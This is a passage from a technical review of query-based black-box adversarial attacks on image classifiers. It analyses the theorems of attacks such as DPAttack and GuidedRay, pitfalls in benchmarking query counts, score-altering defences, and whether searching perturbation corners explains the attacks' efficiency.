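Liu and colleagues also tested Blacklight, a defence that detects attackers by the similarity of their successive queries. Blacklight caught ADBA and RayS every time, and DPAttack on 76.5 per cent of the images. When they added random noise to DPAttack's directions, it escaped detection on every image. They did not add such noise to ADBA or RayS, so the experiment shows that noise defeats the detector, but not that DPAttack is inherently stealthier.

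### What DPAttack's theorems establish

The first theorem gives a number of independent random sign vectors that is enough for one of them to have a cosine similarity of at least ζ with the gradient. That number grows as e^(Cdζ²), where d is the number of pixel values and C is a constant of at least 1. For CIFAR-10, with C = 1 and ζ = 0.1, it is about 15 trillion for a 50% chance of success. RayS builds each direction from the last instead of drawing at random, so we can't infer much from this about how many queries it needs. The theorem also can't hold for every gradient, because if only one entry of the gradient is non-zero, no sign vector has a cosine similarity above 1/√d, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10.

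A second theorem covers RayS's tree search and its agreement with the gradient signs that FGSM uses. The number of correct signs minus the number of wrong ones is at least

( ‖g‖₁ / G ) · (1 − ϖ),

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, G is an upper limit on any one of them, and ϖ is the total relative error from choosing the wrong blocks. Liu and colleagues assume that the error at each level is small, which is most of what one would want to prove. Even with no error the guarantee is modest. If G is ten times the average entry, it promises only 55 per cent correct signs.

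According to the third theorem, DPAttack's starting direction agrees with the gradient signs better than chance, on average. The theorem assumes the random noise correlates with a stand-in for the gradient. But the attacker draws the noise without knowing anything about the network, so each pattern is as likely as its negative, and the average agreement with any fixed gradient is zero. Smooth noise can still help, because a patchy pattern may agree or disagree with the gradient more strongly than pixel noise does. An attacker who tries several patterns can then keep the best. The short distances measured on ResNet-50 don't depend on the theorem.

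The last two theorems compare searching by runs with searching the dyadic tree. If the gradient signs form coherent blocks and the starting direction is weakly correlated with them, searching by runs finds at least as many correct signs, in expectation, as the dyadic tree does after any number of queries. The number of queries per gradient block is then on the order of the number of runs that overlap the block, compared with log₂(d/b) for the dyadic tree, where b is the block size.

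Liu and colleagues support this by measuring the blocks formed by the largest 2 per cent of gradient entries. These blocks contain only about one pixel value in convolutional networks and two in transformers, which gives estimates of about 1 flip for runs and 16 to 17 for the dyadic tree. But a block of one pixel value can overlap only one run, so the estimate for runs would be about 1 whatever the starting direction. The runs average about 8 to 25 pixel values, so flipping whole runs can't set such small blocks separately. The dyadic estimate is also too high, because a full pass takes only about two flips per sign, as in SignHunter. The ablation is much better evidence for searching by runs than these theorems.

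### GuidedRay: finding a direction that reaches the target

RayS is poorly suited to targeted attacks. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) ran RayS as a targeted attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. In 10,000 queries per image, RayS never found a direction that reached the target class at any distance.

GuidedRay requires at least one reference picture that the classifier already assigns to the target class. It searches for a usable direction as follows:

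1. Alter the reference at random, by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours.
2. Subtract the original image and keep only the signs of the differences.
3. Query one point in this direction, at a radius equal to the root-mean-square difference between the two pictures.
4. If the classifier returns the target class, find the boundary by binary search and continue with RayS's block flips. Otherwise discard the direction and start again.

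For example, if two pixel values differ by 0.4 and −0.2 and the radius is 0.32, the attacker queries the perturbation (+0.32, −0.32). This discards the sizes of the differences, so even a direction from a picture of the target class may miss that class. In a scan of 200 points along each direction on ImageNet, 10.1 per cent of directions from target-class pictures reached the target class, compared with 0.5 per cent of directions from pictures of other classes.

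Yuan and colleagues report that 47.2 per cent of the ImageNet directions pass the one-query test. This may be the share of usable directions that the test detects, since it can't be the share of all directions if only 10.1 per cent reach the target anywhere.

The random alterations matter because when one direction fails, similar directions tend to fail too. On ImageNet, RayS's candidates had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with one another, compared with 0.45 for GuidedRay's. On CIFAR-100, giving RayS a single direction from the reference helped only modestly.

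In the main tests, Yuan and colleagues gave their attack one reference per image, and they gave the same reference to every rival except RayS. Bounce is a 2024 attack that, like HopSkipJump, estimates the slope of the boundary. The table gives targeted success rates.

| Test | Query budget | HopSkipJump | Bounce | RayS | GuidedRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, ε = 0.03 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 10.8% | 14.1% | 31.3% |
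| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, ε = 0.03 | 5,000 | 51.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, ε = 0.03 | 5,000 | 16.6% | 26.1% | 3.0% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121, ε = 0.2 | 1,000 | 18.3% | 15.6% | 0% | 24.6% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121, ε = 0.2 | 5,000 | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0% | 40.2% |

GuidedRay's successful attacks averaged 1,628 queries on CIFAR-10 and 1,169 on ImageNet. The ImageNet tests used a limit of 0.2, four times the usual 0.05, so they don't show how the attack would perform at the usual limit.

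The search for a first direction limits GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet. With one reference, it found a usable direction for only 42.0 per cent of the images in 10,000 queries, barely more than its success rate after 5,000. HopSkipJump's success rate was still rising quickly, from 25.5 per cent after 3,000 queries to 35.5 per cent after 5,000, so it might overtake GuidedRay with a larger budget. More references let GuidedRay find a direction for more images. With 30, it succeeded on 77.4 per cent of the images within 5,000 queries, although the rival attacks had no comparable help.

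Against two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7 per cent of the images after 5,000 queries, compared with 1.3 per cent for the best competing method. In untargeted ImageNet attacks, where a first direction is easy to find, GuidedRay and RayS performed about equally well, with success rates of 93.9 and 93.4 per cent respectively.

GuidedRay still uses RayS's binary searches once it has a direction, and Yuan and colleagues did not compare it with ADBA or DPAttack. Comparing directions at a common radius might save queries in GuidedRay too, but it would be less reliable than in untargeted attacks. A ray can enter the target class's region and leave it again, so a failed query may mean that the radius is too large rather than too small.

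## How the attacks are benchmarked

Most papers on score-based attacks use nearly the same test. The attacker gets 10,000 queries per image to change the prediction of an ordinary ImageNet network, usually Inception v3, ResNet-50 or VGG-16, with ε set to 0.05. The results are still hard to compare directly, because differences in software and in the choice of average can matter as much as differences between the attacks. Ordinary networks are also now so easy to attack that success rates no longer distinguish the best attacks.

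### The standard test

Andriushchenko and colleagues took 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and ran untargeted attacks on those that each network classified correctly. They compared six attacks. Two of them, DFO-c and DFO-d, use evolution strategies, which repeatedly vary random candidates and keep the best. DFO-c searches continuous values and DFO-d searches discrete ones. Each cell below shows the failure rate, then the average and median number of queries.

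| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 3.4%, 957, 218 | 1.4%, 727, 136 | 2.0%, 394, 36 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5%, 722, 237 | Not reported | Not reported |
| DFO-c | 0.8%, 630, 259 | 0.0%, 270, 143 | 0.1%, 219, 107 |
| DFO-d | 2.3%, 424, 20 | 1.2%, 417, 20 | 0.5%, 211, 2 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |

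Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Bandits, SignHunter and Square Attack themselves, but copied the Parsimonious and both DFO rows from the original papers. The copied results therefore come from tests on different images. Moon and colleagues, for example, tested Parsimonious on 10,000 images.

Before running Bandits, they also fixed an error in its published code. The networks expect images with standardised colour values, but the code skipped this step when it checked which images the network classified correctly, so it attacked the wrong set of images. With the error fixed, the failure rate on VGG-16 was 2.0 per cent instead of the published 8.4, and the average on Inception v3 was 957 queries instead of 1,117.

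In 2026, Dashtbani and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 test with the same ε, query budget and number of images. Square Attack averaged 74 queries, almost the same as before. SignHunter's average rose from 129 to 314, while Bandits' fell from 727 to 428. The order of the three attacks stayed the same, but SignHunter's advantage over Bandits shrank from a factor of 5.6 to 1.4. When figures for two attacks come from different papers, a twofold difference may be due to the software or settings.

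In the same test, NES, Bandits, SignHunter and Square Attack each succeeded on more than 99 per cent of the images, so success rates hardly distinguish them. VGG-16 is even easier to attack. Square Attack's median there is 1 query, so its initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

Settings vary more on the smaller datasets. MNIST tests usually set ε to 0.3, while the CIFAR-10 tests in this report use limits from about 8 to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale and budgets from 1,000 to 40,000 queries. Dashtbani and colleagues set ε to 0.05 on CIFAR-10 too, with a budget of 10,000 queries. Square Attack succeeded on every image against their three ordinary networks, averaging 115 queries on ResNet-18, 119 on a wide residual network and 261 on VGG-16.

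### Why an average over successes misleads

The averages in the table count only the images an attack breaks, so breaking hard images makes an attack's average worse. Suppose two attacks try the same 100 images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The first breaks 90 easy images in 100 queries each and fails on the ten hard ones. The second breaks the easy images in 80 queries each and the hard ones in 5,000 each. The second attack does better on every image, but its average is 572 queries, while the first attack's is 100.

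Charging each failure the full budget corrects this. If F is the failure rate, A the average over successes and B the budget, the average over all images is

(1 − F) · A + F · B.

Counting each failure at the full query budget raises the first attack's average in the example to 1,090 queries and leaves the second's at 572. This is also the average number of queries an attacker uses per image if they continue until they succeed or run out. For Bandits on Inception v3, the average is 0.966 × 957 + 0.034 × 10,000, or about 1,264 queries.

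| Attack on Inception v3 | Average over successes | Average over all images |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 957 | 1,264 |
| Parsimonious | 722 | 861 |
| DFO-c | 630 | 705 |
| DFO-d | 424 | 644 |
| SignHunter | 471 | 566 |
| Square Attack | 197 | 226 |

Counting all images instead of only successes reverses the order of DFO-d and SignHunter. DFO-d needs about 10 per cent fewer queries than SignHunter when only successes count, but 14 per cent more over all images. On VGG-16, DFO-d also falls behind DFO-c, with 260 queries to 229. Square Attack's advantage over SignHunter on Inception v3 barely changes, from a factor of 2.4 to 2.5.

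A few failures can dominate the corrected average. DFO-d fails on 2.3 per cent of the images, but those failures contribute 230 of its average of 644 queries. In a test on 1,000 images, one more failure adds about 10 queries to the average. The result also depends on the budget, since an attack that fails within 10,000 queries might succeed after 11,000 or never. The corrected average is therefore only a lower limit on the average number of queries needed to attack every image successfully.

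### Success curves and shared images

A curve of success against queries avoids reducing the results to one number. For each number of queries q, it shows the share S(q) of images that the attack has broken by then. Its height at the end is the success rate, and the point where it reaches half that height gives the median over successes. The corrected average is the area above the curve, up to the budget:

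(1 − S(0)) + (1 − S(1)) + … + (1 − S(B − 1)).

The average number of queries per image is the sum of the number of unbroken images before each query, divided by the total number of images. An image that the attack breaks on its tenth query is counted ten times, and an image it never breaks is counted once for every query in the budget.

Two attacks' curves of success rate against queries can cross, which a single average doesn't show. On Inception v3, DFO-d broke about half the images within 20 queries, while SignHunter needed 95 to break as many. By 10,000 queries, SignHunter had broken more images. DFO-d is therefore the better choice for an attacker limited to 20 queries, and SignHunter for one who needs to break nearly every image. Andriushchenko and colleagues plotted the first 200 queries separately and found that Square Attack outperformed the other attacks in that range too.

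If an attack's schedule depends on its query budget, its results partway through a long run can understate how well it would perform on a smaller budget. For example, Square Attack's success rate after 1,000 queries of a 10,000-query run may differ from its rate with a schedule designed for 1,000.

Another solution is to average only over images on which every attack succeeded. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this in a test with a Euclidean limit, which included SimBA-DCT, an attack that adds or subtracts one wave pattern at a time. On Inception v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries over its own successes and SimBA-DCT averaged 651 over its own, but SimBA-DCT failed on 35.5 per cent of the images and Square Attack on 7.1 per cent. On the images where Bandits and both of these attacks succeeded, Square Attack needed fewer queries than SimBA-DCT, averaging 352 against 647.

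This comparison is fair on the shared images but doesn't measure performance on the rest. The weakest attack largely determines which images count, so adding a poor attack removes hard images for all the others. Readers also can't compute the figure from published averages, because it requires the result for each image.

Query counts of any kind exclude computation on the attacker's own machine. For example, the standard test doesn't count RIBA's many updates between queries, although they may matter to someone attacking many images.

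### BlackboxBench and newer architectures

*BlackboxBench* puts 29 query-based attacks and 30 attacks that rely on substitute models into one code base, which reduces the problem of incompatible software. It divides each query-based attack into four parts so that researchers can replace one and keep the others: choosing a starting image, querying the network, generating a new perturbation and deciding whether to accept it. The benchmark uses CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, and reports 14,950 evaluations, each testing one attack on one network under one setting.

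BlackboxBench ranks MCG first among score-based attacks and CISA first among label-only attacks. But MCG also uses a substitute model, so its lead doesn't show how much an attacker can achieve with queries alone. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) cites the same benchmark as evidence that Square Attack is the strongest score-based attack, which is compatible with MCG's ranking only if Fu and colleagues exclude attacks that use substitute models. BlackboxBench covers attacks published from 2017 to 2023, so it doesn't compare ADBA, DPAttack or GuidedRay with older methods.

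Average query counts vary between papers partly because their test images differ. Images far from the decision boundary need more queries across many different attacks, so a sample with more of these images makes those attacks look slower.

BlackboxBench also finds that ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 resist query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. It attributes this to smoother decision boundaries.

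In tests from 2026, a transformer was also harder to attack than a convolutional network, but the size of the difference depended on the attack. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) used ε = 0.05 and only 1,000 queries per image. Bandits succeeded on 87.1 per cent of images for ResNet-50 and 76.5 per cent for ViT-B/16. Square Attack succeeded on 99.5 and 97.9 per cent, so the transformer offered almost no protection against it.

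Fu and colleagues chose one correctly classified image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and allowed Square Attack 2,500 queries per image, again with ε at 0.05. The attack succeeded on 98.4 per cent of the images against WideResNet-50, 96.9 per cent against RegNet-Y and 84.9 per cent against MaxViT-T, which combines convolutions with transformer layers. MaxViT-T would make a more useful standard target than VGG-16 because it leaves room for a better attack to show improvement.

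### AutoAttack, RobustBench and strongly defended networks

*SoK* (2023) surveys pitfalls in evaluating black-box attacks. *RobustBlack* criticises recent work for using large perturbation limits, small networks and undefended targets, and recommends the protocol of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For ImageNet, RobustBench sets ε at 4/255 (about 0.016), less than a third of the usual 0.05.

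AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Square Attack is the only one that uses no gradients, so it can reveal weaknesses that gradient masking hides from the others. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, it outperformed the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST networks in the original AutoAttack tests. Its value in AutoAttack depends on whether it breaks images that the other attacks miss, not on how few queries it uses.

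RobustBlack tested black-box attacks on networks from the leaderboard, using 5,000 ImageNet images. Most of the attacks use substitute models, but Square Attack and the random sign-flip attack use only queries. The table gives the success rates of these two attacks at the RobustBench limit. The first three networks in the table use standard adversarial training. The other four, two Swin transformers and two ConvNeXt networks, add extensive pre-training and data augmentation.

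| Network | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Sign-flip attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Swin-B | 27.1% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

Square Attack succeeded about a third as often as AutoAttack against the four strongest networks. The query-only attacks therefore missed many adversarial examples within the limit. Larger versions of ConvNeXt and Swin were slightly harder for AutoAttack to fool, but Square Attack's success rate changed little.

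RobustBlack reports that Square Attack's success rate falls from 79.0 per cent on an ordinary ResNet-50 to 16.1 per cent on the adversarially trained one. The 79.0 per cent figure needs some caution, because the paper also gives 79 per cent as Square Attack's result at a limit of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale with twice as many queries. The low rates on defended networks have better support, since the 20.6 per cent for ResNet-18 is close to the 21 per cent estimated earlier from Oe and colleagues' test of a robust ResNet-18.

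RobustBlack concludes that networks trained to resist strong white-box attacks also resist black-box ones. This holds for the attacks it tested, but Square Attack is probably not the strongest query-only attack on these networks. In Oe and colleagues' tests, Superpixel Attack and Parsimonious both usually beat Square Attack with 1,000 queries at the same limit. RobustBlack tests neither, so its results probably understate what an attacker can achieve with queries alone.

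### Defences that alter the scores

Some defences alter the scores that users receive but leave the network and its predicted class unchanged. They can lower a score-based attack's measured success without making adversarial examples rarer.

Random Logit Scaling, the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues propose, multiplies all the network's raw scores by a new random factor for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, but the gaps between their probabilities change, so the attacker can't reliably tell whether a perturbation has helped. Square Attack had these results on ResNet-50 with ε at 0.05 and 10,000 queries:

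| Random factor | Success rate | Average over successes | Average over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74 | 74 |
| 0.5 to 10 | 59.5% | 188 | 4,157 |
| 0.5 to 1,000 | 48.5% | 14 | 5,155 |

Under the stronger setting, successful attacks take an average of 14 queries, down from 74, so the attack appears five times faster even though it fails on more than half the images. The remaining successes are probably images that the model misclassifies after one of the first few perturbations, before the attacker needs much guidance from the scores. Counting each failure as using the full query budget shows how much worse the attack has become.

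The defence also changes the ranking of attacks. NES needed about 19 times as many queries as Square Attack on the undefended network, but under the defence's stronger setting it had the higher success rate, at 56.9 per cent. SignHunter's success rate fell from 100 to 21.4 per cent. An attack's lead on undefended networks may therefore disappear on a service that alters its scores.

Dashed Line Defense changes the reported gap between the top two scores using a function with many breaks, so a smaller reported gap may mean the attacker has moved closer to success or further from it. In Fu and colleagues' tests with 2,500 queries, the defense reduced Square Attack's success rate from 98.4 to 27.7 per cent on WideResNet-50, from 96.9 to 23.6 on RegNet-Y and from 84.9 to 9.0 on MaxViT-T.

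The defence of Javeri and colleagues adjusts the model's output probabilities so that changes in them mislead the attacker. With 1,000 queries, Square Attack's success rate fell from 97.9 to 33.8 per cent on ViT-B/16. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it fell from 99.4 to 30.7 per cent, and the average number of queries per successful attack fell from 112 to 11.

These results are for unmodified attacks. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both report weaker protection against attackers who account for the defence. The altered scores are also less useful to honest users. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Random Logit Scaling raised the calibration error (the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy) from 2.7 per cent to 4.0–4.5 per cent.

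## How much of the saving comes from the corners

Explanations for the low query counts of the main corner attacks differ. Moon and colleagues credit avoiding gradient estimates, while Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly credit looking only for gradient signs. Andriushchenko and colleagues write that searching the corners made earlier attacks much more efficient, but they attribute most of Square Attack's efficiency to how it draws its squares.

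The attacks differ in so many ways that any of these explanations could be right.

| Attack | Points queried | Moves | Image structure used | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Interior, with tiny probes | Small step along estimated gradient signs | None | Scores |
| Bandits | Interior, with tiny probes | Small step along the signs of a running estimate | Square tiles | Scores |
| Frank-Wolfe attack | Interior | Part of the way towards an estimated best corner | None | Scores |
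| Continuous evolution strategy | Interior, often close to the limit | Redraws all tiles at once | Square tiles | Scores |
| Discrete evolution strategy | Corners | Redraws all tiles at once | Square tiles | Scores |
| Parsimonious | Corners | Flips the best block in a batch | Blocks that split into four | Scores |
| SignHunter | Corners, in the first pass | Flips halves, quarters and so on | Order of the pixel list | Scores |
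| Square Attack | Corners | Overwrites one random square | Stripes, then shrinking squares | Scores |
| Superpixel Attack | Corners | Flips one region | Regions of similar colour | Scores |
| HopSkipJump | Near the decision boundary | Steps along estimated gradient signs | None | Label |
| Sign-flip attack | Perturbations that shrink towards ε | Flips a few random signs | None in the basic version | Label |
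| RayS | Rays towards corners | Flips halves, quarters and so on | Order of the pixel list | Label |
| ADBA | Rays towards corners | Compares two flipped blocks | Order of the pixel list | Label |
| DPAttack | Rays towards corners | Compares flipped runs of equal signs | Wave patterns taken from the image | Label |
| GuidedRay | Rays towards corners | Flips blocks as RayS does | A picture of the target class | Label |

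Attacks that query only corners usually also make large changes, work on blocks of pixels, start from a perturbation that already fools many networks, and have few settings to tune. Each of these features could save queries without the restriction to corners. The two evolution strategies are the only pair of attacks in the table that match except that one queries the interior and the other queries corners.

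### One optimiser, two kinds of perturbation

*Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) introduced these two strategies, which the earlier benchmark table lists as DFO-c (continuous) and DFO-d (discrete). Both divide the image into square tiles, with 30 or 50 along each side of the image. Each tile has one value for each of the three colours, so there are 2,700 or 7,500 values to choose.

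The continuous version represents each value by a real number τ and changes the pixels in the tile by ε · tanh(τ). Since tanh maps every real number to between −1 and 1, τ = 0.5 gives a change of 0.46ε and τ = 2 gives 0.96ε. The perturbation therefore stays inside the ball and can get arbitrarily close to a corner without reaching it.

The discrete version gives each value two numbers, a and b, and draws +ε with probability

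e^a / (e^a + e^b),

and −ε otherwise. If a and b are equal, the sign is a coin toss. If a is larger by 2, it is plus 88 per cent of the time. Every query is at a corner, and the optimiser adjusts a and b to raise the average loss of the corners it draws.

Meunier and colleagues combined these encodings with several optimisers from the Nevergrad software library, using their default settings. The simplest, (1+1), keeps the best point found so far and adds random noise to it. It doubles the noise after a success and cuts it by 16 per cent after a failure. The noise comes from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very large jumps. Another optimiser, CMA, draws several candidates at a time and learns which values should change together. Diagonal CMA learns only how widely to vary each value, which takes much less computation.

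In the benchmark table, the discrete attack needs a median of 20 queries on Inception v3, against 259 for the continuous attack, but it fails more often. However, the discrete attack also used a different optimizer and fewer tiles (Diagonal CMA with 30 tiles per side, against full CMA with 50).

Meunier and colleagues also ran both versions with Diagonal CMA and the same number of tiles. The table gives the success rate, the median number of queries over successes, and the average number over all images, with each failure counted at the full budget. This average is calculated from the published success rates and averages. The budget was 10,000 queries per image, or 100,000 for the targeted attack, and ε was 0.05 unless stated otherwise.

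| Test | Continuous: success rate, median, average over all images | Corners only: success rate, median, average over all images |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, 30 tiles | 97.2%, 189, 798 | 97.7%, 20, 644 |
| Inception v3, 50 tiles | 98.7%, 191, 745 | 97.4%, 38, 732 |
| ResNet-50, 30 tiles | 99.0%, 95, 360 | 98.8%, 20, 532 |
| ResNet-50, 50 tiles | 99.9%, 121, 383 | 99.2%, 62, 692 |
| VGG-16, 30 tiles | 99.9%, 55, 184 | 99.5%, 2, 260 |
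| Inception v3, 50 tiles, ε = 0.03 | 96.5%, 429, 1,287 | 94.1%, 293, 1,342 |
| Inception v3, 50 tiles, ε = 0.01 | 79.2%, 1,175, 3,631 | 71.3%, 849, 3,717 |
| Inception v3, 50 tiles, targeted | 94.0%, 3,797, 12,362 | 64.2%, 4,619, 41,550 |

The corner version has a lower median query count than the continuous version in every untargeted test. Over all images, however, it saves queries only on Inception v3 at the usual limit, by 19 per cent with 30 tiles and 2 per cent with 50. On ResNet-50 it needs 48 to 81 per cent more queries.

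The corner version's lead on Inception v3 also depends on the loss. When Meunier and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the gap between the probabilities of the true class and the most probable other class, the continuous version with 30 tiles averaged 597 queries over all images, while the corner version averaged 672. The corner version still had a much lower median, 27 queries against 167.

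### Why the medians differ so much

The corner version's first query changes every pixel value by the full ε. The continuous version starts with smaller changes, averaging about 56 per cent of ε per pixel value if it begins at zero with a spread of 1, as in the published pseudocode. This difference can decide whether the first few queries succeed on an image that is already close to being misclassified.

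Many images can be attacked successfully with little or no search. Meunier and colleagues tested single random perturbations that set each tile to +ε or −ε, and found that these often fool ordinary networks. The best number of tiles was the same for all three networks and every ε they tried. On VGG-16, half of the corner version's successes took at most two queries, before the optimiser had learned much. On Inception v3, random tiled noise in the continuous encoding succeeded on 38 per cent of the images without any learning, and half of those successes took at most six queries.

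An interior search can start as quickly as a corner search if it draws larger perturbations. On ResNet-50 with 30 tiles, the continuous version with Cauchy noise had a median of 19 queries, compared with 20 for the corner version. With 50 tiles, the medians were 32 and 62. Cauchy noise pushes more values close to the limit, so these results suggest that the low medians come from nearly full-size perturbations, whether or not the attack is restricted to exact corners.

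The two encodings are not perfectly matched. The corner version has twice as many numbers to learn, although Meunier and colleagues report comparable results with one number per value. Noise is a more serious difference. The corner version can draw different corners from the same a and b, so the optimiser may reject a good setting after an unlucky draw. Its worse results on hard images may therefore be due to a poor search method rather than a shortage of adversarial corners.

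The targeted test supports this explanation. The discrete evolution strategy failed on 35.8 per cent of the images, but Parsimonious, which also uses only corners, succeeded on every one, so corners were enough to reach the target class. The evolution strategy's failures could be due to its noisy search or to its tiles, which stay fixed throughout, whereas Parsimonious can split its blocks.

### Large changes and blocks

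Bandits and the continuous evolution strategy both use tiles and may query the interior, but Bandits measures slopes with tiny probes, whereas the evolution strategy tries perturbations large enough to succeed on their own. Meunier and colleagues ran both on Inception v3 with 50 tiles per side. Over all images, Bandits averaged about 1,436 queries, and the continuous strategy with Diagonal CMA averaged 745. Restricting it to corners lowered the average only to 732.

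About 98 per cent of the saving over Bandits therefore came before the search was restricted to corners. With 30 tiles, the share was about 80 per cent. The attacks also use different update rules, so large changes may not account for all of that saving, but the restriction to corners adds little on this network.

Using the full limit still matters a great deal, since Square Attack needed about nine times as many queries on ResNet-50 when the limit was less than a third as large. A search that stays well inside the ball gives up much of the available change in loss. An attack restricted to corners always uses the full limit, but the continuous strategy can also reach it by letting τ grow.

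Changing pixels in blocks also saves queries within a corner search. Square Attack's ablation compared two versions that both stayed at corners. The version that changed squares, with one sign per colour channel, used less than a quarter as many queries as the version that changed scattered pixels with independent signs.

The unstructured version can also be set beside two interior attacks:

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Points queried | Blocks | Average over successes | Failure rate |
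|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Interior | Tiles | 727 | 1.4% |
| Square Attack with scattered pixels | Corners | None | 393 to 401 | 0.0% |
| Continuous evolution strategy, full CMA | Interior | Tiles | 270 | 0.0% |
| Square Attack | Corners | Squares | 73 | 0.0% |

The corner search without blocks beats Bandits even though it doesn't use tiles, so blocks can't explain all of the improvement over Bandits. But it needs almost 50 per cent more queries than the continuous evolution strategy, which can search the interior. So searching only the corners isn't enough to beat a good interior search that uses tiles.

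Even this inference is weaker than it looks in the table. The evolution strategy was tested on different images, and Bandits averaged 428 queries in the 2026 repeat, which nearly closes its gap to the unstructured corner search. NES would be a better comparison for that search because it has no tiles. It needed about 1,400 queries in the same repeat, 3.5 times as many as the corner search, but part of that difference comes from NES's tiny probes and the queries it uses to average them.

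### A good start and few settings

A good starting point mainly helps on easy images, as with Square Attack's stripes. The pattern is stronger for the evolution strategies, where the differences are large in the median query count but small or reversed in the average. Reporting only medians in a benchmark will therefore make savings from the first few guesses look like savings from the corners.

SignHunter has no settings, which is a practical advantage because attackers can run it as published against an unknown network. Bandits depends on careful tuning, but not every interior attack does. The continuous evolution strategies achieved their results with default optimiser settings.

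Some corner searches still need tuning. Increasing the number of tiles from 30 to 50 per side raised the discrete evolution strategy's average on ResNet-50 from 417 to 617 queries. Square Attack is less sensitive to its one setting.

### Corners under a Euclidean limit

The case for searching corners depends on the shape of the allowed region. Under an l2 limit, the Euclidean length of the perturbation can be at most R, so the allowed region is a ball of radius R. SignHunter adapts to this limit by searching the corners of the largest cube that fits inside the ball. Each corner changes each of the d pixel values by R/√d, which uses the whole permitted length but spreads it evenly.

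The l2 version of Square Attack can concentrate the perturbation where the network is most sensitive. It picks two square windows in the current perturbation, removes the change from one, and uses the l2 norm this frees to make a larger change in the other.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared these attacks on the adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry's group, with a budget of 10,000 queries. The table gives accuracy under attack. SimBA changes one pixel at a time in this test.

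| Radius | PGD, one run | PGD, 100 restarts | SignHunter | Bandits | SimBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 95.9% | 80.1% | 87.6% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 94.9% | 32.4% | 75.8% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 93.8% | 12.5% | 58.1% | 0.6% |

At a radius of 2.5, SignHunter left accuracy at 94.9 per cent, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4 per cent. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute SignHunter's failure to its restriction to the cube's corners. Bandits, which is not restricted to the corners, also did far better than SignHunter.

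The small size of the cube may explain the failure just as well. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, so at a radius of 2.5, moving to a corner changes each value by only 2.5/28, or about 0.09. The network had been trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per value, and even the best attacks at that limit left it about 88 per cent accurate. A search of the cube's interior would therefore probably fail too.

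An attacker who concentrates the same Euclidean length on 25 pixels can change each by 0.5, well beyond the changes the network learned to resist. Running Bandits inside the same cube could separate the effect of the corners from that of the cube. If Bandits also left the accuracy near 95 per cent, the failure would come from spreading the change too thinly, not from ignoring the cube's interior.

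A separate ablation on ImageNet suggests that corners can still be a reasonable starting point under this limit. The l2 Square Attack averaged 660 queries on ResNet-50 when it started from a random corner of the inscribed cube, compared with 616 from its usual start. The increase was small because the attack's later moves could leave the cube.

### The case for each kind of search

The strongest evidence for interior search comes from the matched evolution strategies, which used the same optimiser and tiles. Allowing smaller changes raised the success rate from 71.3 to 79.2 per cent at ε = 0.01, and from 64.2 to 94.0 per cent in the targeted test. It also lowered the average over all images on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. An interior search can succeed even where no corner is adversarial, as the disc example showed.

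A continuous search can also come close to a corner search on a defended network. Meunier and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on an adversarially trained wide residual network, with ε at 0.03125 and a budget of 20,000 queries. Continuous CMA succeeded on 40.2 per cent of the images, Parsimonious on 42 per cent, and one 20-step run of PGD on 36 per cent. However, the version of CMA with 20 tiles per side needed 1,676 queries per success, compared with 1,130 for Parsimonious. Meunier and colleagues did not report results for the discrete evolution strategy on this network.

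The best evidence for searching corners comes from comparing the strongest attacks of each kind. On ordinary ImageNet networks, Square Attack beats all the evolution strategies, including on tasks where the discrete evolution strategy did badly. In the targeted Inception v3 test, Square Attack and continuous CMA both succeeded on every image, but Square Attack averaged 4,584 queries and CMA 6,662. SignHunter failed on only 1.1 per cent of its targeted images, although it averaged 8,814 queries on a much smaller sample.

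Corners also simplify the search. The attacker chooses between two values instead of a continuous range, every query has a chance of succeeding, and the changes are usually large enough to survive rounding. These are good reasons to start with a corner search on an ordinary network. But Square Attack's lead over CMA doesn't measure the value of the corners, because Square Attack can place squares anywhere while CMA must use a fixed grid.

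### The missing experiment

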